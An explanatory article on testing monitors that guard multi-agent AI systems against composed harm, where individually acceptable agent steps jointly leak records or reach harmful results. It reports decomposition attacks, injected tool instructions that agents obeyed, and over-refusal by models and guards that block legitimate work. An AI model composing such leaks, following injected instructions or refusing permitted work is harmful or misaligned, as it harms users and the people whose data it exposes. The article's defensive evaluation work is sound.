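# Matched benign controls and false-positive rates in evaluations of composed harm

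## Why harmful cases alone cannot judge a monitor

Composed harm is a harmful result that several AI agents, calls or sessions produce together, though each contribution looks acceptable alone. An AI agent here is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database or an email client, and reads the outcome. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a multi-agent system as one whose agents can affect what each other does or knows. They argue that failures in such a system cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so an inspector who checks each agent separately may find nothing wrong.

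The usual safeguard is a monitor, a component that flags or blocks agent work. It may be a trained classifier, a second language model acting as a judge, or a plain rule. The natural way to test a monitor is to collect cases of composed harm and count how many it stops. Designers need that count, but a monitor that blocks all joint work gets a perfect score, however many harmful cases the test includes. Detecting this problem requires benign cases, preferably matched benign controls, which are legitimate tasks that resemble the harmful ones in everything except what makes those harmful.

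### How acceptable parts form a harmful whole

Agents often divide work through a coordinator, which splits a task, passes the pieces to worker agents and combines their results. Each worker has its own context (the text it can read) and may see only its own piece. Commercial products already work this way. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of one model, and Claude Code, which delegates subtasks to subagents. A composition is a set of contributions combined into one result.

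A company might run four agents, a coordinator and three workers. One worker holds customers' names, another their purchases and the third their insurance claims, all filed by customer number. The coordinator collects the three lists, joins them on the customer number and emails the joined record. A list of names or of purchases under bare numbers reveals little about anyone, but the joined record can reveal much more. In the illustration from which these fields are taken, in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), it shows that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, apparently to watch for one. If the coordinator emails that record to an outsider with no right to it, the company has leaked a customer's private health worry, although no single worker disclosed it.

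Now suppose the recipient is an auditor whom the company has authorized to inspect these records. The workers send the same messages, and the coordinator performs the same join and calls the same email tool. Only the recipient and the permission differ. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes the general principle of contextual integrity, under which sending accurate, available data to the wrong recipient or for the wrong purpose can violate privacy. The email to the auditor is therefore the matched benign control for the harmful email to the outsider.

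Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a case much like this example in *Deny Without Disabling*. They split protected records into fragments, confirmed that every fragment passed a check for the complete record, and then put the same proposed actions through two kinds of review. Reviewing the fragments one by one let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions, while reviewing them together let through none. Both kinds of review let through 459 of 480 authorized actions. Zhang and colleagues built the fragments for the experiment, so the results show how the failure works but not how often it happens in ordinary business.

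Composed harm is not limited to private data. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested agent skills, which are packaged procedures that an agent can load and run. In one test, a skill that only looks things up feeds a skill that acts on what it is given. Such skills led to almost no harm when run singly but reached a harmful end state in up to 33.6% of trials when chained. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the point formally. It limits each agent's leakage to I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, where I measures how much the agent's output Oᵢ reveals about its own sensitive variable Sᵢ. Every agent in a pipeline can stay within its limit while the pipeline as a whole leaks considerably more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones passed on.

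### Four counts and four rates

Any test with both harmful and benign cases produces four counts. The counts below are for a hypothetical monitor that reviews the whole plan, tested on 100 harmful emails to outsiders and 100 matched benign emails to auditors.

| | Harmful cases | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 90 | 8 |
| Monitor does not flag | 10 | 92 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign cases that it flags, is 8 / (8 + 92), or 8%. Each rate uses a single column of the table, so doubling the number of auditor emails, with the new ones drawn from the same source, should leave both rates about the same.

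Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, calculated across the columns of the table as 90 / (90 + 8), or about 92%. Doubling the number of auditor emails would lower it, since the reviewer would flag about 16 of them and still only 90 harmful ones. Precision therefore depends on the mix of cases. The test's designer chose the even split in the table, so it is not evidence of the base rate at the company, which is the share of all cases in the setting where the monitor will run that are harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) observe in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark designed to study it. They report recall at an FPR below 10%, reasoning that a deployer can stop or escalate only a small fraction of benign traffic.

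### Four monitors, ranked twice

Suppose the company is choosing among four monitors, all invented, and tries each on the same 200 emails.

- The block-everything monitor stops every joined record, whoever the recipient is.
- The single-message filter reads each worker's message separately and flags any that would be sensitive by itself. It fires only on the odd occasion when a worker puts more than its own share into one message.
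- The keyword filter flags a run that contains words such as "claim", "customer" and "export".
- The whole-plan reviewer reads all the messages, the joined record, the recipient and the recipient's permission.

| Monitor | Harmful flagged, of 100 | Place by harmful cases alone | Controls flagged, of 100 | Controls left to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-everything | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole-plan reviewer | 90 | 2 | 8 | 92 |
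| Keyword filter | 80 | 3 | 75 | 25 |
| Single-message filter | 5 | 4 | 2 | 98 |

A company that tested only on outsiders would buy the block-everything monitor. That monitor has perfect recall, but its FPR is 100%, so no auditor ever receives a record. This is blanket refusal, the extreme case of over-flagging, which means flagging or blocking benign work. When the agent itself declines the work, the usual name is over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues note that refusing every consequential action can earn "a perfect deny-side score" while disabling what the team was built to do. They also argue that an evaluator who observes only prohibited sends cannot distinguish a controller that always suppresses the record from one that suppresses it only when policy forbids the use, because both let zero prohibited sends through. The same argument applies to any test that uses only harmful cases.

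The keyword filter's failure is harder to notice than blanket refusal, which is easy to recognize once someone tries to use the system. The filter catches 80 of the 100 harmful emails, ten percentage points below the whole-plan reviewer, and a buyer might accept that gap for something cheaper and faster. But it also flags 75 of the 100 benign controls, a false-positive rate 67 points higher than the reviewer's. Flagging 155 of the 200 emails at random would catch, on average, 77 or 78 harmful ones and as many benign ones, so the filter is barely better than chance. Its recall is high because it flags most emails, since the words it looks for occur in nearly every joined customer record.

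Harmful cases expose the single-message filter, which misses 95 of them. They can reveal a monitor that fires too rarely, but not one that fires for the wrong reason. Benign cases alone have the opposite problem, because a monitor that never fires would rank first. Combined scores measure performance on both, so they all require harmful and benign cases.

Real systems show the same pattern. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues put two values of the same kind into a single task, one that policy allowed the agents to send and one that it forbade. A reviewer that judged only the kind of content withheld most of the forbidden values, but no run both withheld the forbidden value and delivered the permitted one. When the reviewer could tell which value was which and a fixed rule enforced its decision, about 99% of runs did both.

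Patil and colleagues found a less stark contrast when they tested defences on 119 scenarios, balanced between sensitive inferences and harmless ones. In one defence, each agent reasons about what the questioner may be after. This blocked 89 to 97% of sensitive queries, depending on the model. In another, the agents pool their histories and vote, with a single objection enough to block, and this stopped 86 to 90%. The first defence looks stronger on sensitive queries alone, but it left only 52.9 to 61.6% of the benign tasks successful, against 66.3 to 70.2% under voting. Patil and colleagues prefer voting for its balance. Some of the benign failures come from the difficulty of the work rather than over-flagging, since agents using ordinary step-by-step reasoning and no special defence completed only 64 to 76% of the benign tasks.

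Zhang and colleagues found that inserting a relay agent between two others reduced unsafe proposals, but it also reduced the authorized actions the team delivered, although the content had not changed. A team that has become worse at its job will leak less, so someone who counted only leaks would record the decline as an improvement in safety.

### Why composition sharpens the problem

Any content filter can flag harmless material, but a filter checking a single message can usually rely on wording, since a request for a stolen password uses different words from a request for a recipe. Wording helps much less with composed harm, because by definition each part looks acceptable. The monitor can still see the structure, in which several agents supply fragments, a coordinator joins them, and the result leaves the company. A monitor could learn these signs from harmful cases, but they also describe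 what the company installed the agents to do. Patil and colleagues make this point about customer data, where useful work such as linking purchase histories or spotting redundant insurance claims depends on such joins.

Legitimate security research can also resemble an attack. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents built their own tools, specialized and reviewed one another's findings. One group of 45 found 266 vulnerabilities. If a monitor's only input were dozens of machines probing the same software and sharing results, there would be some reason to flag the activity as preparation for an attack, but blocking all such activity would stop defenders as well as attackers.

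Zhang and colleagues note that a deterministic control must make the same decision in the forbidden case and the permitted case if it receives identical information in both. In the customer record example, a monitor might receive the fragments and the join but not the recipient's permission. If the two emails match in everything the monitor receives, it flags both or neither. Over a set of such pairs, its recall equals its FPR, regardless of its threshold or the capability of its underlying model. It can score 100% on the harmful half only by also blocking every permitted email to an auditor. A large gap between recall and FPR on well-matched controls is therefore evidence that the monitor is using the fact that separates the cases, provided no accidental difference within the pairs reveals the answer.

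Testing on harmful cases alone can also mislead the people who build monitors. Suppose a developer adjusts the whole-plan reviewer so that it flags any record containing a health claim. Recall may rise from 90% to 95%, and the change would look like progress on a harmful-only test even if it blocks half the audits. Attack success rates have a similar limitation. Xie and colleagues use this kind of measure to show that chained skills are dangerous, and it suits that purpose. It would be an incomplete measure of defences, however, because forbidding agents to chain skills at all would bring the rate close to zero.

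### How rare is composed harm?

Designers generally assume that benign compositions vastly outnumber harmful ones. If so, over-flagging is the error most users will encounter, and even a false-positive rate of 8% could produce far more false flags than true ones. The assumption is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from the company's public interface for developers. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and the vast majority scored low. Anthropic suspects that many of the rare calls that looked riskiest were safety tests. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the study examined calls in isolation and could not reconstruct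 how they combined over time. Three lookups and an email would each score low whether the email went to an auditor or an outsider. The mostly low scores are therefore consistent with no composed harm, but also with a fair amount of it.

There are no direct counts of compositions. Zhang and colleagues leave their prevalence in natural workflows to future work. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that organizations seldom connect agents to one another by design, except in coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents. There is not yet much ordinary multi-agent work from which to estimate a rate.

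General figures on misuse do not give the rate of harmful compositions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but the bans cover breaches of the terms of service and of regional restrictions as well as harmful use. A count of accounts also cannot be converted to a rate per composition, because the number of compositions each account runs may vary from none to thousands. Hostile activity is common in some settings. According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, the security vendor Thales classed two fifths of web traffic as malicious bots. Those are mostly not teams of language-model agents, and a vendor's definition of "bad" may be broad, but the figure is a reason not to apply a low base rate from one setting to another. A company whose four agents serve only its own vetted staff can justify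 a very low base rate. If it opened the same agents to anonymous requests from the internet, it would need a new estimate based on its own traffic.

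## Building benign controls that match the harmful cases

The easiest way to build a matched benign control is to start from a finished harmful case, identify the one fact that makes it harmful, and change that fact so that the same work becomes legitimate. The hard part is keeping everything else the same, because a run by several agents can contain dozens of messages. If the harmful and benign versions differ in any other feature, such as the length of the plan, a monitor can use that difference to score well without detecting harm.

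### Changing one fact

In the customer-record example, the emails to the outsider and the auditor are only roughly matched because they differ in address as well as permission. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar address would tell them apart without checking permission. In a stricter pair, both emails go to the same audit firm on the same day in June, and only the firm's entry in the company's access register differs.

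| | Harmful case | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Send the joined customer record to the audit firm today | Same |
| Agents | One coordinator, three workers | Same |
| Subtasks | Three lookups, one join, one email | Same |
| Tools | Customer database, email | Same |
| Workers' messages | Names, purchases and claims under customer numbers | Same, word for word |
| Recipient | The audit firm's usual address | Same |
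| Access register | Permission ended on 31 March | Permission ends on 31 December |

This case is harmful because the firm's permission has run out. It helps to write that fact as a single sentence before editing anything. If the sentence needs an "and", the pair probably has two differences. The monitor must also receive the register entry, because otherwise it cannot tell the two cases apart.

Each of the other rows rules out a shortcut. If the harmful cases involved customer data and the controls involved travel bookings, a monitor could pass by flagging customer data. It could also pass by flagging emails if only the harmful cases ended in one, or by flagging sensitive words such as "claim" and "export" if only the harmful cases contained them. The flow of information needs to match too. If the workers in the control reported directly to the auditors and nobody joined the lists, a monitor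 that flags every join would appear to check permissions.

Benign controls should also match the harmful cases in the number of agents, especially the number holding a piece of the record. When Zhang and colleagues split one record among 15 workers, a reviewer with access to every message failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 runs. Adding workers with unrelated jobs made no difference.

The more closely a benign control matches its harmful case, the less obviously harmful that case tends to be. Sending records to last year's auditors, whose permission has expired, is a milder wrong than sending them to a thief, and some people would call it a clerical lapse. A designer can keep some loosely matched pairs alongside the strict ones and report the results separately. A monitor that handles the thief but fails on the expired permission probably relies on the recipient's address.

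Some cases depend on a physical fact rather than a permission. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built controls for computer-use agents by changing one such fact. For example, in a booking for a pregnant client, they lowered the hot tub's temperature from 40 °C to 32 °C. The procedure is the same for any fact, as long as one edit reverses the correct answer.

### Where the method comes from

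The idea is older than language-model agents. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses tests of reading and reasoning that models could pass by exploiting accidental patterns in the examples. One such test asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appeared in the contradictions but almost never in the pairs where one sentence followed from the other. This pattern came from the habits of the people who wrote the examples, but a model could use it to guess the answer without reasoning about the sentences.

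Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. They called the resulting groups contrast sets. An accidental feature of the original survives a small edit, so when the answer changes, the feature no longer predicts it. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. The researchers also measured consistency, giving a model credit only if it got every item in a set right.

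Two of their recommendations apply directly here. The people who designed the test should write the edits, because they know which distinction it is meant to capture. They should also write them without checking how a particular model responds, or the set will be tailored to that model's weaknesses. A designer who keeps only the controls that today's monitor flags would make this mistake. Short texts take modest effort to edit, and for many of the datasets about a person-week of work produced roughly 1,000 edited items.

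Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A model that fails a contrast set has the distinction wrong, but a model that passes may still have it wrong, because nobody can write every possible edit. A monitor that passes 100 pairs about expired permissions may still fail when the permission is valid but covers only half the record.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots that refuse harmless questions. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe questions made by minimal edits. For example, one question is about killing a Python process (a running computer program) and its counterpart is about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 model, with its original built-in instructions, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical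 overfitting", meaning that the model reacted to certain words regardless of the sentence's meaning. When Llama 2 refused questions about public figures and institutions, it seemed to give too much weight to what was requested and too little to whom it concerned. These results describe models from 2023, but the same error would matter just as much in a monitor for agents that reacted to claims data and ignored the recipient.

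### Five designs compared

A multi-agent run is much longer than an XSTest question, which is a single sentence that an editor can see in full. Test designers have found several ways to construct a benign counterpart to a harmful run, some of which match it more closely than others.

| Design | What differs from the harmful case | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
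| Same task, opposite permissions | The permission | The monitor responds to the permission | Whether it can keep two records apart |
| Two similar records in one run | The permission attached to each record | The monitor applies each permission to the right record | How a monitor that judges only whole runs would do |
| Narrower scope or approved destination | How much data moves, or where it goes | The monitor accepts the compliant version of the job | Whether it reacted to words such as "all" |
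| Benign decomposition of a similar task | The goal | Dividing a job into steps does not by itself cause a flag | Whether it reacted to the subject |
| Background traffic | Nearly everything | How often the monitor flags ordinary work | Whether it uses the deciding fact at all |

The two permission designs come from Zhang and colleagues. The expired audit permission is an example of the same task under opposite permissions, and a designer can run it in two ways. The first is to record the harmful run once, then replay it to the monitor with a different register entry but the same messages and final email. Any change in the verdict must then come from the entry or from randomness in the monitor. The second is to have the agents repeat the whole task under the new permission. They may then write different messages, or the coordinator may notice the expired date and decline to send anything,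 so the result depends on both the agents and the monitor. Replay is the better test of a monitor, but a fresh run is closer to what the company will experience.

One design puts two similar records in the same run. Suppose the coordinator prepares John's record and another customer's, and the audit covers only the other customer. The monitor should stop the email containing John's record and allow the other. Judging only the kind of content fails here, as it did when Zhang and colleagues tried it, and so does stopping the whole run. This design suits monitors that rule on individual actions. If a monitor gives one verdict per run, neither verdict is correct for both emails, so the designer should put the two records in separate runs.

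Company rules often restrict how much data an agent may move or where it may go, so a narrower version of the harmful task is a natural control. The control might send totals for each district instead of individual records, or send the joined record to an internal compliance inbox. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built their controls this way in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*. These controls look like real work because a careful employee would have requested this version of the task. They are also harder to match, because narrowing the scope changes the wording ("all customers" becomes "customers in the northern district"), shrinks the data and can shorten the plan. A monitor may respond to any of those differences.

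A looser kind of control keeps the step-by-step format of the harmful case but replaces its goal. *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes DecomposedHarm, a dataset that uses such controls. Its agent portion contains 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks, according to Pramod and colleagues, who built their own benchmark on the dataset. Each harmful task is adapted from AgentHarm, a collection of openly malicious agent tasks, and splits one goal into three to thirteen requests (median seven) that look innocent individually. The benign tasks are ordinary multi-step jobs "of the same shape", and each harmful task has a benign partner with the same number.

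A monitor that does well on these pairs does not flag every job that arrives in steps. It may still flag the legitimate version of a harmful job, because the two tasks in each pair have different goals and therefore use partly different words. The tasks do overlap somewhat: when Pramod and colleagues inserted steps from benign tasks into the paired harmful tasks, 94 of the 582 combined runs had two nearly identical requests in a row, because the two tasks often open with the same research step.

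That insertion made the harmful runs much longer than the benign ones. In the basic version of the benchmark, the lengths are fairly close, with harmful runs averaging 30.4 messages and benign runs 27.6. In the harder version, Pramod and colleagues lengthened only the harmful runs, to an average of 42.1 messages, and compared them with the same benign runs. Many monitors score each message as it arrives and flag the run once any score passes a threshold, so they are more likely to flag longer runs. A monitor with a 1% chance of flagging any message, whatever it contained, would flag 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%, of runs with 28 messages, and 1 − 0.99⁴², or about 34%, of runs with 42. It would appear slightly able to detect harm even though it had no such ability. This effect probably explains only a small part of their results, since their better monitors also separate harmful from benign runs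 well in the basic version, but inserting unrelated steps into the benign runs too would have removed the doubt.

Background traffic is not matched to the harmful cases. At the company, it would be a random sample of a month's runs, mostly stock reports, meeting notes and password resets. If 2% of those runs join customer records, a monitor that blocks every join would have a false-positive rate of about 2% on background traffic and 100% on the audit controls. A monitor can therefore have a low rate on background traffic and still block all the legitimate work that resembles the harm. Matched controls are all difficult cases, so they overstate how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work. A test needs both, and should report the two rates separately.

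Designers can also vary harm and malicious intent separately to find out which one a system responds to. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of 286 agent tasks, contains 91 pairs that share a domain and a type of trigger (whatever prompts the agent to act) but differ in whether direct harm follows. Another 87 pairs share the domain and the consequence but differ in whether the trigger is malicious. In the customer-record example, the same leak might happen because a thief requests the joined record or because an employee sends it to the wrong firm by mistake. A monitor that catches the thief but misses the employee is detecting hostile requests, which is useful but different from detecting composed harm.

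### Checking that the controls work

A pair of cases can look well matched to the person who wrote it and still contain cues that reveal which one is harmful. The benign case may also not actually be benign, or may be impossible to complete. Most checks for these problems take little work compared with building the cases.

People should use a written policy to decide which cases are harmful, before they know what any monitor decided. Otherwise, a reviewer who learns that a capable monitor flagged an audit email may start to find something wrong with it. Monitors and judges should not see the human labels either. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether teams of agents stay within their authority, the judge receives the user's request, the stated limits and the record of the run, but not the annotated answers.

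Agreement between labellers is only informative if they are independent. Pramod and colleagues had a language model mark the first harmful action in each harmful run, after removing the attacker's stated goal and the existing labels from the text. When a second copy of the same model rated 40 of the runs, it chose the same message in 37. A model from another company agreed with the first on 27. The disagreements were mostly about whether an action was harmful, and much less often about where it occurred. Two copies of one model share their assumptions about harm, so their agreement on 37 of 40 runs is weak evidence that the labels are correct. At least some of the labels should come from people, or from models with different developers.

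A designer can test for accidental clues by training a simple classifier to tell harmful runs from benign controls using only length and vocabulary. It might count the messages and words in each run and learn a weight for every word. The classifier has no information about permissions, so it should fail. If it succeeds, a monitor could also tell the runs apart by length and vocabulary. The check follows from what Gardner and colleagues found about stray words, though safety benchmarks do not seem to report it routinely.

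The classifier will succeed if it can read the deciding fact, so the designer should first replace the register entry in every case with the same neutral phrase. The designer must also keep both members of a pair in the same half when dividing the data for training and testing. If a pair is split, the classifier tends to give the test case the label of its nearly identical twin in the training half, which is always wrong because the two have opposite labels. The score then falls below chance and hides any clues that exist.

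After training, the classifier can predict which member of each unseen pair is harmful. With 100 pairs, chance alone would give about 50 correct answers, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time. If the classifier scores that high, the designer should check which words carried the most weight and rewrite those cases. A score of 53 is reassuring, but there could still be a weak clue that only a larger set of pairs would reveal. Designers can also vary the wording of the deciding fact. If every benign register entry contains the word "authorized" and no harmful one does, a keyword filter would pass. To prevent this, a harmful case can use the same word in an expired entry, such as "authorized until 31 March."

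Model-written cases can contain another clue to which runs are harmful. Pramod and colleagues used a language model to write the agents' side of each run, and for harmful runs the model was given the attacker's goal, which might have affected its writing. To check, they regenerated 50 harmful runs without revealing the goal. The monitor they tested flagged 42 of the original versions and 40 of the new ones, so revealing the goal seems to have made little difference. They note that the monitor could still be using other clues left by the generator.

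In a test of composed harm, no single message should distinguish the harmful case from its control. To check this, the designer can show a reviewer one message at a time and ask whether it is acceptable. For SEAM, Zhou and colleagues showed a model single screens and then all of them together. On average, the model could tell harmful tasks from their controls only when it saw the full set. If one message is enough to tell the two apart, the case may still be a fair test of content filtering, but it does not belong in a test of composition.

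**Completion without a monitor.** Before using a control to measure over-flagging, the designer should confirm that the agents can complete it without a monitor. Otherwise, failures caused by the difficulty of the task, like those in the experiments by Patil and colleagues, would be wrongly attributed to the monitor.

The check requires a definition of "finished". *MasDrift* lists the required steps for each task and counts the task as complete only if the agents carry out all of them. For the audit email, the steps might be that the coordinator retrieves all three lists, joins them correctly and sends the result to the right firm. Agents vary from run to run, so each control needs several attempts. If the agents never succeed, the designer should repair the control, or remove it together with its harmful twin so that the two halves still match. The controls that fail tend to be longer and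 more complicated, and monitors may also flag these most, so removing them may lower the measured false-positive rate. The report should therefore state how many controls the designer removed and why.

Reasonable people will disagree about some cases. Suppose the audit firm has permission to inspect insurance claims, but the joined record also contains purchases that hint at an illness. One reviewer may consider the purchases part of the audit, while another may consider them a leak. Security work produces many similar disputes.

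The rule for handling disputed labels can change the false-positive rate substantially. In the earlier example, the whole-plan reviewer flagged 8 of 100 audit emails. Suppose that labellers disagreed about 6 of the 100, including 5 of the 8 that were flagged. The false-positive rate is 8 / 100, or 8%, if the disputed emails count as benign, and 3 / 94, or about 3%, if they are set aside. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the flags could therefore cut the reported rate by more than half without improving the monitor. To prevent this, evaluators have to choose the rule before the monitor runs. One workable rule is to have two people label every case independently, move any case on which they disagree to a separate disputed set, and publish the monitor's flags on that set beside the main rates.

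A written definition of harm reduces the number of disputes. Pramod and colleagues gave their raters one that counts an action as harmful if carrying it out causes damage, unauthorized access or an irreversible bad outcome, and that excludes public research and unsent drafts. Using this definition, the main rater found no concretely harmful action in 105 (about 9%) of the 1,164 runs that the benchmark had classed as harmful. The researchers excluded those 105 runs when they measured how promptly monitors responded. The figure suggests that evaluators need to check labels inherited from an earlier dataset before treating them as true.

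Evaluators need to decide how to score flags on near misses and refusal twins. *MasDrift* defines a near miss as a run in which the acting agent has lost track of a restriction but has not yet broken it. At the company, the coordinator might forget that the permission has an end date but happen to send the record before that date. Flagging this run is a false alarm if the policy concerns outcomes, but a correct warning if it concerns safe procedure. Refusal twins, which are copies of harmful runs changed so that the agent declines at the end, raise a similar question because the harm never took place.

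### A worked case

The study by Ahad and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. They examined requests from ordinary employee accounts that lead a coordinator to write a three-step plan whose combined result breaks company policy. Their main experiment used only 14 attack scenarios, drawn from finance, security and personnel work, but it included controls, which they describe in enough detail to check.

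Ahad and colleagues paired ten benign controls one-to-one with attack scenarios. Each control kept the domain and general method of its partner but stayed within policy, for example by using aggregate figures where the attack used individual records, or an internal channel where the attack used an external one. They excluded two controls because the coordinator failed to produce a plan. This was reasonable, since the detectors had no input, but it left eight controls for 14 attacks, so at least six attacks had no counterpart. The controls are numbered 1 to 10 and the attacks 1 to 16 (two of which were not in the main experiment). If matching numbers indicate pairs, no control covers the three personnel scenarios, which are the closest to the customer-record example. In those scenarios, separately permitted fields join into a record that identifies someone.

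Ahad and colleagues also wrote a policy-compliant variant of each of the 14 attacks, which they used to check one of the detectors.

| Detector | Flagged on the attack side | Flagged on the benign side |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, built to detect hidden instructions | 11 of 14 plans | 8 of 8 controls |
| WildGuard, a general safety classifier | 16 of 42 subtasks | 7 of 24 subtasks |
| Policy judge, a language model scoring plans from 1 to 5 | 14 of 14 plans | 5 of 14 compliant variants |
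| Data-flow rules | 12 of 14 plans | 0 of 8 controls |
| Plan reviewer, a language model that must cite a broken rule | 10 of 14 plans | 0 of 8 controls |

Four other classifiers flagged no subtask on either side.

Prompt Guard's recall of 79% would look respectable without the controls, but it also flagged every control. Ahad and colleagues conclude that it was detecting business automation in general. The tool was designed for a different problem, so this result doesn't count against its ordinary use. WildGuard flagged 38% of the attack subtasks and 29% of the benign ones. Ahad and colleagues found that it was reacting to words about scope, a weakness that controls with a narrower scope are prone to. They also found that it never flagged the final step, where the violation took place.

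The policy judge has perfect recall, but it also flagged 5 of the 14 compliant variants (36%). A plan counted as a violation if it scored at least 4, but one of the five flagged variants scored only 3. Applying the same threshold to both violating and compliant plans would reduce the false positives to 4 of 14 (29%), which is still too many for a tool that would interrupt legitimate work.

The wording of the requests is a possible confound. Language models worded the attacks, but Ahad and colleagues worded the controls themselves because their generating system was designed to violate policy, and poor controls from it would have distorted the false-positive rate. The attacks and controls may therefore differ in style as well as in legality, and a detector could respond to the style. Wording affected other results in the study, where 71% of scenarios ended in a confirmed attack with the models'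 wording, against 44% with the researchers' wording. Having the models and the researchers each word some attacks and some controls would separate the effect of style from that of legality.

In the single-message check, the policy judge read the subtasks individually, and the highest-scoring subtask reached 4 out of 5 in 12 of the 14 scenarios. The simple classifiers missed these subtasks, but a language model could often find something suspicious in one of them without reading the whole plan. Many of the scenarios are therefore less purely compositional than the classifier results suggest.

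The most important problem is with the headline result, that the plan reviewer and the data-flow rules together detected all ten confirmed attacks with no false positives. Ahad and colleagues counted a scenario as a confirmed attack only if it met five conditions, one of which was that the plan reviewer judged the plan unsafe. All 14 scenarios met the other four conditions, so the reviewer's own verdict decided which ten counted, and the reviewer could not have missed any of them. Its verdicts on the other four scenarios were uncertain, which excluded them from the total. If all 14 plans broke policy, the reviewer's recall was 10 / 14, or 71%. If some of the four were harmless, its recall was higher. Labels from people who had not seen the reviewer's verdicts would have settled the question.

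The benign controls avoid this circularity because they were chosen without using the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer cleared all eight, and also the five compliant variants that the policy judge had flagged. But eight controls are weak evidence that the false-positive rate is zero, and the standard that Ahad and colleagues set in advance was lenient. It allowed a false-positive rate of up to 40%, so the reviewer could have flagged three of the eight controls and still passed.

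The data-flow rules are in some ways better supported, since their output did not help to define an attack. They flagged 12 of the 14 plans and none of the controls. But they work partly by matching keywords, and they check for external transfers and excessive scope, the features the researchers removed when they wrote the controls. Testing whether the rules wrongly flag legitimate work would require controls that keep those features but are still permitted, such as sending a full customer record to an outside auditor with current permission.

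## Scoring blocked harm and completed work together

A test with matched pairs measures how much harm the monitor stopped and how much legitimate work the agents finished. Before combining those results, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an error on the benign controls and whether to count errors per message, per agent or per run. The same monitor can have a false-positive rate of 0.5% or 18% depending on the unit.

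### What counts as a false positive

A monitor may flag the run for a person to check while the audit email goes out, or it may block the email. Both are false positives, but the evaluator should count them separately because a block makes the company miss an audit, while a flag takes a reviewer a few minutes. A monitor can also change how the agents behave. If its warning goes back to the coordinator, the coordinator may refuse the job, ask the user to confirm a permission already recorded in the register, or send the record without the insurance claims.

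Evaluators need a rule for scoring clarifying questions, because asking is sometimes the right response. *AgentGuard* (2026), which tests a guard for coding agents, counts a request for clarification as a correct response to a harmful step planted in the task. On a benign control, an evaluator can count a question as needless if the agents already had the answer. Silently degraded work is harder to notice because the monitor's log may contain no block. Only a check of the finished work, such as one using the lists of required steps in *MasDrift*, would show that the claims were missing.

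The trial runs that show whether agents can complete the controls without a monitor also serve as a baseline for over-flagging. In *AgentGuard*, the coding agent wrongly refused in 58 of 300 runs with the guard and in none without it, so the guard accounts for all 58. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the same comparison for agents that act in a physical environment. One agent completed 59.20% of safe tasks when the classifier Llama Guard checked what the agent perceived, and 61.87% with no guardrail. The guardrail lowered the completion rate by less than three percentage points, and the agent's own limitations explain most of the failures.

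The baseline also explains why completion falls by less than the false-positive rate, since the agent would have failed some of the flagged tasks anyway. A stricter guardrail in the same study wrongly flagged 26.76% of safe tasks, but completion fell by 16.7 points, to 45.15%. If the flags fell evenly on tasks that the agent could and could not finish, the expected loss would be 26.76% of the 61.87% baseline, or 16.6 points, which is very close to the observed drop.

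*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) separates refusal from failure by reporting how often an agent refuses benign tasks and how well it performs on those it attempts. An agent can raise the second figure by refusing the hard tasks. Measuring completion across all the benign tasks, including those the agent refuses, avoids that problem.

Completion rates alone can hide why an agent failed. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the data that tools returned to an agent working on a legitimate task. The agent, built on Qwen3-32B, finished the user's task in 1.57% of runs without a guardrail and in 0.59% with one called TS-Guard. Without a guardrail, it almost never refused but carried out the attacker's instruction in 99.49% of runs, whereas with TS-Guard it refused in 94.63%. A guardrail that Sun and colleagues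 trained to help the agent revise its plan raised completion to 61.59%, while attacks succeeded in 6.05% of runs. The agent could therefore have safely done much of the work it refused under TS-Guard.

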